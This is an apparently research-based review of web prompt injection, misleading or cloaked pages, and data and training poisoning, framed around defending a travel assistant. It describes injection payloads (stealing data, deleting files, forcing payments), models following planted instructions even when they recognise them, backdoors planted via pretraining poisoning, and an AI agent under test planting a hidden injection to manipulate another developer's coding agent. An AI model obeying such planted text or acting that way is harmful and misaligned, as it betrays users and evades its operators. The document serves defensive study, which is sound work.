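Until recently, most evidence about indirect injection came from laboratories. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for it on the web. They searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They also looked up such phrases in Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers.

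A matching phrase alone is weak evidence of an injection, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore grouped the matches, inspected examples in context and labelled similar cases together, then checked the rest one at a time. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

The reviewers accepted all matches in headers without checking them by hand, because they assumed such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. The assumption is plausible, but 7,887 injections, about half of the total, depend on it, and it shows only that someone was addressing a machine.

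Injections are rare on the web as a whole. The Common Crawl pages, which give the best estimate of their frequency, contained 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts searched (a host is roughly one website). Rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular sites, and lower for air travel and banking than for job listings, web hosting and shopping. These figures are mildly reassuring for the travel company, but an average over the whole web is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who works to get a page to the top of the search results.

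Khodayari and colleagues also worked out who had placed the Common Crawl injections.

| Who placed the text | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 80.6% | 179 |
| People with listings on a platform, such as job advertisements | 2,124 | 17.6% | 25 |
| Commenters and other users | 220 | 1.8% | 81 |

Site operators dominate the count partly because an operator can add the same header to every page by changing one setting. Commenters and other users were responsible on 81 of the 285 hosts, more than a quarter. A defence against only one of these groups would miss the injections on many hosts.

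Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common, which asks for random numbers, appears 3,504 times. Another, which asks the model to repeat a fixed piece of text for ever, appears on 1,018 of the study's 2,042 hosts. Almost exactly as many hosts sent a header with one particular name, so a single operator or shared server software may be behind half the hosts in the study. Probably far fewer people decided to plant an injection than the totals suggest.

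About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers never display. Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages containing the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements in January 2026 and found that 2,703 were hidden, only 236 were visible, and most of the rest were gone. However, their test for hiding was broad enough to include text whose contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum, so some of the "hidden" text may be pale grey writing that most people can read.

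Many injections had been online for a long time. The Internet Archive had saved some of the affected pages a year earlier, and about 66% of those pages already contained an injection then.

Only 13 of the injections, on 10 hosts, were meant to extract secrets. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish. There were 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyright, and 3,096 meant to expose bots, for instance by getting any AI that filled in a job application to include a telltale phrase. A further group of 1,521 promoted a product, person or source. Some injections belong to more than one group.

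### What the keyword search missed

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. A search for known English phrases can miss other languages, disguised spelling, new wording and instructions that aren't phrased as commands. It also cannot read text in images. Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login, and a server can be set up to send its crawler a clean page while sending AI agents a different one.

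The search is best at finding careless work, because the stock phrases of prompt injection are well known and a careful attacker will avoid them. The method also helps to explain why 99% of the injections it found contain a direct order to abandon the current task, since many of the search phrases were themselves such orders. The figure is therefore weak evidence that subtler injections are rare.

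A later scan suggests that most HTTP headers aimed at AI agents are harmless. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, examined 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites sending such headers, but only 30 injection attempts. The earlier study found 1,640 hosts with header injections, but most of them came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers had searched for suspicious phrases. Andrews's company, Signals Corps, also read the llms.txt files, which websites provide as guides for AI systems, of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

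### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 different injections, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 runs.

| Format given to the model | Runs in which it followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
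| Snapshot of the displayed page, with its structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text followed the injection most often, in 8% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups of models given plain text. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference between formats to clues that plain text lacks. Page code can show that a sentence is in an invisible box, but a text extractor drops that information and puts the sentence alongside visible text, such as a hotel's opening hours.

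Page code and raw responses seem safer than they are because many of those pages were too long for the model, which failed before producing a usable summary. The snapshots are better evidence that structure helps, since they caused few errors and still had a low rate of successful injections.

In six runs, the model recognised the planted instruction as an injection but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

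The rates are low partly because the injections are crude. The people who wrote them mostly used one fixed text for every AI system and probably never found out whether it worked. A criminal who tests a page against a particular assistant can keep rewriting it until the injection works. The models in the trials also had no tools, so the trials could not test whether an agent would have paid or sent anything. An error rate of a few per cent would still matter to a travel company whose assistant reads millions of pages.

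*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports a test on real visitors to a personal website. For 11 days in April 2026, pages on the site contained one of three invisible prompts asking AI agents to contact a particular address and give their names. The server logged 59 requests, 11 of which were the site owner's own tests. The other 48 are some evidence that agents followed the prompts, but an ordinary crawler can request any address it finds in a page without following the prompt. A request that included an agent's name is much stronger evidence.

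### Pranks, advertising and fraud

Brunner, Liu and Pande, researchers at Google, published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026 under the title *AI threats in the wild*. After filtering out harmless mentions, they sorted most of what they found into six groups:

- pranks, such as making an assistant talk like a baby bird
- guidance for AI systems that summarise the page
- self-promotion, including text that seemed to come from automated marketing software
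- attempts to keep AI agents away
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to destroy files on the user's computer

SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes several prompt injections found on websites. One site included a warning to AI systems that its content was dangerous, presumably so that they would refuse to read it. Others included instructions to send passwords and network addresses to an email account. According to Google, another site sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading, which could waste their operators' computing budget.

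Google found little sophistication in the malicious examples. Most seemed to come from individual site owners experimenting, and they did not use the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts with that percentage, so the rise could mean a few dozen extra pages or many thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers. This may be the most important gap for an assistant that reads travel forums and social posts. Google is studying social media separately.

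Security companies, which look specifically for malicious sites, have found more alarming cases. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes twelve, including pages designed to make an agent donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a stranger's account. A spa's website contained instructions to give only favourable reviews, and a job seeker's website contained instructions for screening software to rate the candidate highly.

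The most elaborate example was a page for a fraudulent "military glasses" advertisement, which contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 presents this as the first real-world bypass of AI ad review but says it knows of no confirmed success against a working review system, so the case is better evidence of a serious attempt than of a successful bypass.

Unit 42 found 37.8% of its injections in plainly visible text, a far higher share than Khodayari and colleagues found. The two groups searched different material and classified text as visible or hidden differently. Unit 42 counts a line in a page's footer as visible, even though few people read that far. A filter that removes only hidden text would miss many of the injections Unit 42 tracks.

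In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported two campaigns that used search engine tricks to attract AI agents. Its report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes a fake documentation site which claimed that programmers needed a $3 licence to fix an error. Hidden text told AI agents to pay. Zscaler gave an agent a browser, a means of payment and no spending limit, then ran it with 26 models in a sandbox with no real money. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

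The other site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to rank it as the official address. GPT-5.4 judged the fake site legitimate when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it appeared alone. No model misjudged the fake site when it also had the real one for comparison.

These results are hard to classify. The fake documentation showed human visitors the same demand for money, so a model that paid may have believed a lie rather than followed an order. The fake DeBank site contained false publisher details as well as hidden commands, and the comparison with the real site suggests that missing information was a large part of the problem. Removing every command from these pages might still have left some models deceived.

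It is also unclear whether any real agent lost money. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. A limit on each payment will therefore not protect the travel company from a fraud that relies on many small payments.

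The reports from security companies overlap, so their case counts can't simply be added together. The running-shoe site on Unit 42's list is also on Zscaler's, which links it to the same group of software repositories as the fake documentation. Other names on Zscaler's list suggest sites aimed at agents that book restaurants or apply for visas, tasks close to the travel assistant's own. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten cases from live sites, including fraud and attempted theft of access keys, but Forcepoint found them using the same kind of stock phrases as the larger searches. More recently, Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. If those tools spread, the crude wording found so far will be a poor guide to future attacks.

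### When an instruction becomes an attack

The studies count different things because they define indirect prompt injection differently. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, defines it as planting "malicious instructions" in the data or tools a model uses. Khodayari and colleagues counted any text that functions as an instruction to an automated system, including thousands of requests to leave personal data or copyrighted work alone.

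Intent is a poor test for a service to apply because the assistant has only the text. Many sites contain a command to delete files. Unit 42 gives such commands its highest severity rating, while Google thinks the authors it found were mostly experimenting or joking. Both could be right, but the command would do the same damage whatever the intent. The attacker may not be human, either. SC Media reports that an AI agent under test by the UK AI Security Institute posted a hidden injection on a real developer's public project to try to manipulate the developer's own AI coding agent.

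An injection's effect depends too much on the system that reads it. An order to delete files does nothing to a model that can only write summaries, but could be disastrous for an agent that controls a computer. A harmless effect can also be a warning. If one page can make the travel assistant talk like a bird, another might be able to make it recommend the wrong hotel. Effect is still useful for deciding which injections to deal with first.

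The best test is probably whether the writer has any right to direct this assistant on this matter. This fits the definition, in which the model follows someone "instead of its user or operator", and doesn't require guessing at motives. Applying the test to the hard cases gives the following results.

| Text on the page | The writer's authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher asks AI readers to add context to a summary | None over the summary | An injection in form, though the user may want the context |
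| A site asks AI systems not to crawl it | Some, over access to the site | A legitimate request, unless it gives other orders too |
| A joke tells assistants to change their tone | None | An injection with little effect |
| A seller tells assistants to call its hotel the best | None | An injection that works against the user |

The publisher's request is the most sympathetic case. For example, Unit 42 opens its own article with a note telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A good assistant would do that anyway, and it can use the note as information about the page when deciding what would help the user. Similarly, if a hotel asks AI agents to mention building work, the assistant should pass on the fact if it is relevant, without giving the hotel control over the rest of the answer.

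A "do not crawl" notice is different from other instructions hidden in web pages because website owners have long been able to state which automated visitors they want. They usually do this in a file called robots.txt, but AI agents do not always respect it, so some owners now put instructions in the page itself. An operator should honour a clear request to stay away. But the owner has authority only over the site, so a notice is an injection if it also contains instructions to delete the model's data or sends the model to a page that never finishes loading, whatever the owner's grievance.

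A seller's claim on its own web page, such as "the best hotel in Lisbon", is advertising, and the assistant should weigh it like any other claim. An instruction to repeat that claim to the user as the assistant's own opinion is an injection, because the seller is trying to use the user's trust in the assistant.

Authority can also change during a task, because users sometimes delegate it to outside content. A traveller might ask the assistant to follow the check-in steps in a hotel's email. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks, and found that existing tests of defences largely overlook them. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside content can score well on those tests, but it would prevent the assistant from completing the check-in. The assistant should follow the hotel's instructions about which form to fill in and when to arrive, but not a request to forward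 the traveller's bank letters, even if the email lists it as the next step.

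## Misleading pages that give the model no instructions

A hotel can try to win a travel assistant's recommendation by claiming to be quiet when it is next to a nightclub. Such misleading content may be false or merely slanted, but it contains no instructions.

Defences against injection either look for text meant to direct the model or prevent such text from changing what the agent does. Neither approach helps when a page misleads without giving instructions. An assistant asked for a quiet hotel compares the descriptions and recommends the hotel that sounds quietest, even if it is noisy. The fixed programs that Piet and colleagues propose would produce the same result. They prevent control-flow hijacking, in which an attacker adds steps to the task, but not outcome manipulation, in which the agent keeps to its task and still reaches a result the attacker chose.

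### Planted facts

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website about an invented hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists. Germain explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a tip had suggested AI answers were this easy to manipulate. Gizmodo reports that within 24 hours Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above search results) were repeating the article almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated its claims too, but Claude did not, or at least not as quickly. Google's summary later changed to state that no prominent technology journalists were known for the sport.

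The contest was easy to plant because nobody else had written about it. Fraudsters exploit the same weakness to plant telephone numbers. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*, Alex Rivlin called a number that AI Overviews reportedly gave for the cruise line Royal Caribbean, reached an impostor and later found $768 in fraudulent card charges. TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers* reports that Google and ChatGPT also gave this number for Disney and Princess Cruises. An ordinary program could have flagged a number attributed to three competing companies.

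Removing the source pages may not correct the answers immediately. In a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that many of the pages behind the false number seemed to be gone, but that ChatGPT's information can take time to update.

### Networks that repeat one claim

Some campaigns publish the same kind of claim on many pages. *Engine Fault* (Woodard, 2025) describes more than 150 fake support pages impersonating 14 airlines. The Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, spreads Russian propaganda on a larger scale. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

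Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked four chatbots 13 questions based on such claims, repeating them in two countries to collect 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited the network. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for combining answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

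Nearly all the citations came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call these gaps "data voids" and think they explain the results better than deliberate manipulation does. But the two explanations are compatible, since an attacker can look for a void and fill it, as Germain did. Data voids are also common in travel, because few people have written independently about any one small hotel.

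A newer audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), found that chatbots handled false stories better than the AI summaries on search pages did. Reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Half of the questions assumed that the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them wholly unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries did worse than the ordinary results, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. That may be true, but a planted claim has the fewest competing sources when the question is rare.

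### Pages written to win a recommendation

Sellers now rewrite their pages to appear more often in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Much of it is harmless and may help users find relevant facts. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a seller uses this practice to promote a product that doesn't suit the user.

They wrote 600 shopping requests for products such as office chairs and baby monitors, and used a commercial shopping agent to collect candidate products and sources. In each trial they replaced one seller's page with a misleading version and left the other sources truthful. Some versions omitted a serious limitation or claimed a feature the product lacked. Others presented the seller's page as an independent buyer's guide or added vague references to experts and benchmarks. Franklin and colleagues class this kind of authoritative-sounding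 framing as semantic manipulation. For comparison, the models also saw a truthful page in the same format.

The table gives the share of trials in which the unsuitable product reached the model's top three.

| Model | Truthful page | Selective comparison, no instructions | Page with instructions to AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 84.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
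| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 91.6% | 95.5% |

On two of the three models, a slanted comparison worked better than a page that gave the model instructions. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was only a little more resistant. The product reached its top three in 72.6% of trials on average, up from 4.6% with the truthful page. Gemma often recommended the product even when its answer still identified the flaw.

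Telling the models to disregard instructions in their sources made little difference. The average rate fell by 2.2 percentage points for Gemma and rose by 3.0 for Qwen. The best defence was having the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products. This halved Qwen's rate to 39.1%, still far above the 8.1% it had with a truthful page.

All these trials began with the misleading page already in the model's context. A real seller would first have to get the page into the search results, so the rates measure how much damage a page can do once the assistant reads it, but they don't measure how often that happens.

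### Pages that only AI visitors see

Search companies call it cloaking when a site sends automated visitors a different page from the one people see. Google treats cloaking as spam when the aim is to manipulate rankings and mislead users.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, looked for cloaking aimed at AI agents on 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. They used the same software to request each page, first identifying it as a browser and then as an AI agent. They repeated the browser requests to discount ordinary changes such as rotating headlines. When the software identified itself as ChatGPT's agent, 21.2% of sites refused the request and 4.6% sent altered content. Most of the alterations were probably not aimed at AI, because 2.9% of sites also altered their content for a bot with an unknown name.

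Only four sites sent AI visitors text that was written for AI systems and not sent to browsers. On three of them, the text was software documentation or a note to AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in its pages for AI visitors but not in those for human readers or Google's search crawler.

The method could miss a careful fraudster. It compares text, so it can miss a changed price, and the researchers could not send requests from an AI company's own network addresses, which some sites check. A site can also recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguished seven AI browsing agents from people by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

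The refusals may be a bigger problem for the travel company than the altered pages. If a hotel's real website blocks the assistant and a fake booking site doesn't, the assistant can read only the fake one. Chen and colleagues found that travel sites were among those that tend to block all automated visitors. However, Anthropic's own page fetcher, which sites can verify by its address, received 77% of the pages that had blocked the researchers' imitation of it. The company can therefore reduce the problem by giving its assistant an identity that sites can check.

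### Whether falsehood belongs in a security threat model

Piet and colleagues exclude fake reviews, and anything else that would deceive "a human or a non-AI program as well", because they want to fix weaknesses in models and agents. The exclusion is also practical, because a security team can test whether an agent sent an email it should not have sent, but nobody can check every claim on the web. NPR's audit also gives the exclusion some support, since the chatbots handled propaganda better than ordinary search did.

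Others count falsehood as a security problem because an AI service can spread it. Singh and colleagues warn that language models can amplify misinformation on a large scale, although they focus mainly on errors that models invent. The OECD lists Germain's test in its incident monitor as an AI incident because the systems had already repeated the false claims to users (*ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, 2026). Google clarified in May 2026 that its existing spam rules cover AI answers in search, according to PPC Land (2026).

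The case for leaving misleading pages out of the threat model is strongest for false hotel reviews, because a traveller reading them directly might also believe them, and the travel company cannot check whether a room was quiet last March. But that traveller may notice that several reviews use the same phrases, whereas the assistant's user sees only a sentence saying that guests find the hotel quiet. One set of fake reviews can also affect everyone who asks the assistant about that city.

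A fake support number can also fool people in ordinary search results, but the threat still belongs in the threat model. An AI answer can present the number without the shabby page it came from, so the user loses clues that might have raised suspicion. The company also has a good, easy fix, which is to take support numbers only from a directory it has checked.

A forged price is worse because the assistant can pay. Suppose a hotel shows AI visitors a low rate to win the comparison, then charges more at checkout. No person sees the false rate, but the exclusion still seems to apply because an ordinary price-comparison program would accept it too. The company can stop the overcharge without detecting the false rate by having a program compare the final charge with the amount the user approved.

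It is therefore more useful to ask whether the service hides the clues, spreads the falsehood to more people or acts on it than whether a person would also be deceived. The telephone number and the price clearly belong in the threat model. The review belongs there too, as a risk the company can reduce but must partly accept. The company should list all three separately from prompt injection, so that nobody takes a good result on an injection test as evidence of protection against lies.

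### When several sources are really one

A service can rank sources by reputation, look for corroboration, and show citations so that users can check its answers. All three depend on sources being independent of each other and of the people who benefit from the claim.

Ranking pages by reputation fails when an attacker can publish on a reputable site. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that fraudsters had planted false airline numbers on compromised government and university websites, which many ranking systems would trust. Gizmodo could not reproduce the resulting false answers in a quick test, so it is unclear how long they lasted. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models could also come to prefer a less credible source when its information appeared more than once. The paper's remedy reduced this effect by up to 79.2%. *When Optimization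 Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes demoting suspected pages during selection and then limiting how the model uses any that remain, so that the defence does not rely on ranking alone.

Several reports don't corroborate a claim if they are all copies of one report. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no knowledge of their own to check them against. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when shown one report and 71% when shown three identical reports attributed to different outlets. For phi4, the share rose from 21% to 90%. These are small, older models, and the rates may not apply to current ones. Such copying is common, however, and the paper found near-copies at another outlet for 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 news articles.

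Telling a model that reports were copied helped only sometimes. When a note explained that three identical reports came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of the claims fell from 76% to zero, but Llama's and phi4's hardly changed. When the reports were reworded and a note identified them as rewrites, even Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 36% of the claims.

A more reliable approach is to remove the copies before the model reads them. In a test on real articles with inserted claims, showing phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies cut its acceptance of lies from around 60% to 9%. The rate was 34% when the copies were rewrites with invented details. Metales and colleagues have no solution for outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately.

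To count sources properly, a service has to trace each one to the place where someone originally gathered the facts, which *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls its evidence root. Ten travel blogs that paraphrase a hotel's press release share one root, the hotel. A model may recognise this and still weigh the blogs incorrectly. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models giving too much credit to several publications from one medical trial, so the service should probably do the counting in ordinary software.

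Citations help only if the source supports the claim and the user can inspect it. Research at Washington University in St. Louis, reported by NPR, found that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that models with search often answer from the short extracts in search results without opening the page. Asking for citations can even help a dishonest seller. When Wen and colleagues required a reason and a citation for each recommendation, two of the three models promoted the unsuitable product more often, perhaps because the misleading page offered text that was easy to cite.

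Even a user who follows the link can miss cloaking, because the page that opens is not the one the assistant read. Chen and colleagues recommend that answer services fetch each page a second time, identifying themselves as a browser, and flag any text that appears only in the version served to the AI. The travel company could do this for every hotel it is about to recommend, and compare the prices separately.

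## Poisoned content that persists in training data, retrieval stores and memory

Poisoned content is material that someone plants so that it persists in training data, a retrieval store or a memory and affects later use. It can contain a hidden instruction or just a lie. The attacker acts once and the effect appears later, often for people who have never seen the attacker's page, whereas an injection on a live page affects only the agents that open it. Fetching a hotel's page twice may expose a false price today, but it does nothing about a false claim that the assistant saved last month.

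Where the content persists largely determines whom it can harm and how hard it is to remove.

| Place | Who is at risk | How long the effect lasts | How to find it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every user of a model trained on the copy | As long as the model is in service, or longer if a later model learns from the same copy | Search the data, and test the model for odd behaviour | Clean the data and retrain |
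| Retrieval store | Anyone whose question matches the passage | Until the store drops or refreshes the passage | Check which passages the model read before a bad answer | Delete the passage and its copies |
| Memory | Usually one user, or everyone if users share a memory | Until the note expires or someone deletes it | Trace each note to the session that produced it | Delete the note, then check what later sessions did with it |

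The travel company controls its retrieval store and its assistant's memory. It can't clean the provider's training data, but it can ask how the provider collects and checks that data, and it can limit what the assistant may do in case the model is compromised.

### Getting planted text into training data

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

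An attacker can poison image datasets that consist only of web addresses and captions. Users download the images later, and by then some of the sites have lapsed and been taken over by new owners. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets of this kind, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify the targeted picture 60% of the time.

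The other weakness was in Wikipedia's periodic snapshots, which developers use because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. A malicious edit that is online when its article is copied stays in the snapshot, even if an editor removes it from the live article minutes later. The researchers estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. The real figure would be lower because the estimate doesn't account for bans or limits on how fast one person can edit. They also checked two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them using lapsed addresses, and found none.

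Wikipedia is a tiny part of what models learn from, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much text posted in public comment sections would end up in training data. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they inserted comments into stored copies of pages from Common Crawl and ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The estimate multiplies three probabilities:

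$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment survives text extraction}) \times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

The values were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. This exceeds Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents), but an attacker would have to attempt every page in the archive to reach it. The figure may also be too high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not show. Text in automatically placed advertisements would not have entered the training data, because it does not appear in the plain text extracted from the crawler's copy. Advertisers are therefore less of a threat to training data than to an assistant browsing live pages.

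### The 250-document study

Early experiments measured poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four attacks to measurably affect the finished chatbot. Measured this way, large models seemed safer because they learn from more text, so an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount to reach 0.1%.

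In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

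The documents gave the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In this case the behaviour was harmless. The models produced gibberish after a certain phrase and wrote normally otherwise. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

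The researchers measured success by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger indicated noticeably worse writing, and the poisoned models' scores rose by more than 200. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the backdoor switched the model from English to German, and when the poisoning took place during fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller set of examples.

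Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety rules. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

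Graf and colleagues combine the 250-document figure with their own inclusion rate and conclude that an attacker would have to try to post comments on between 100,000 and a million pages, which could be done automatically. This estimate is less certain than either number behind it because the poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens and contained gibberish, whereas the planted comments were readable questions and answers averaging fewer than 40 words. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would be enough to poison a model.

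### Whether later training removes the poison

Two studies from 2026 took up the question of later training, and their results point in opposite directions.

Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, it raised the models' preference for the favoured company by about 20 percentage points. After further training on clean instruction-following examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

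Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that poisoning had a more lasting effect on larger models. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, again with 0.1% of the data poisoned, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. The table gives the share of test prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced that command.

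| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that the user's own request may contain | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string planted in material the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The studies may disagree because one planted a general bias and the other planted a backdoor activated by a trigger. Training a model to be a good assistant probably gives it some practice in fair comparisons, which would reduce a general bias. The same training contains no examples with the trigger, so it may leave the backdoor intact. Neither paper tests this explanation.

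Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller doses with the rare string. At 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. The exact rate is unreliable because it comes from a single training run and an intermediate dose gave a lower rate. Still, ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study produced a much weaker effect, which suggests that harmful actions are harder to plant than gibberish. All these models are far smaller than those in commercial services. The travel company should treat a backdoor in its provider's model as possible but unproven, and should not rely on the provider's later training to remove one.

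### Defences for training data

A source record is a note of where a piece of content came from, when it was collected and who could have written it. For the image datasets, Carlini and colleagues proposed adding a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if the file does. Anyone downloading an image can then discard it if the hash no longer matches. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted this. The check stops an attacker from swapping images, but it also rejects many harmless ones. Of 2.9 million images still online from one older dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because websites often resize or re-save pictures.

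Fixed snapshots give everyone the same copy to inspect, but they also preserve whatever was on the page when they were taken. Carlini and colleagues suggested delaying each Wikipedia snapshot and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Judging by past edits, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. This approach depends on Wikipedia's editors. For Common Crawl, which has no equivalent, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of a page and treating newly added comments as riskier.

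Dolma 3's filters rejected poor pages but had no particular ability to recognise poison. They passed only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also passed only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, and the difference was not significant. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, but they did not test either idea.

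Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a defence against poisoning. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. This makes sense, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning of a text, including any claims an attacker has planted in it.

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. This helps only if the defender knows what to look for. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor. Graf and colleagues say a developer who discovers poison may have to retrain the model from scratch. Retraining is expensive, and it works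 only if the developer has kept source records good enough to find the poisoned documents.

Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, a backdoored travel assistant still has to request a payment before it can steal money, and the company can block the request. Checking actions would not help against a learned preference for one hotel chain, since the assistant is supposed to recommend hotels. To find such a bias, the company could regularly ask the model to compare similar hotels with their names swapped, much as Graf and colleagues tested their models.

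### Retrieval stores

A passage in a retrieval store has to pass two hurdles before it does harm. The service must pick it for the model to read, and the model must then let it change the answer:

$$P(\text{answer changed}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

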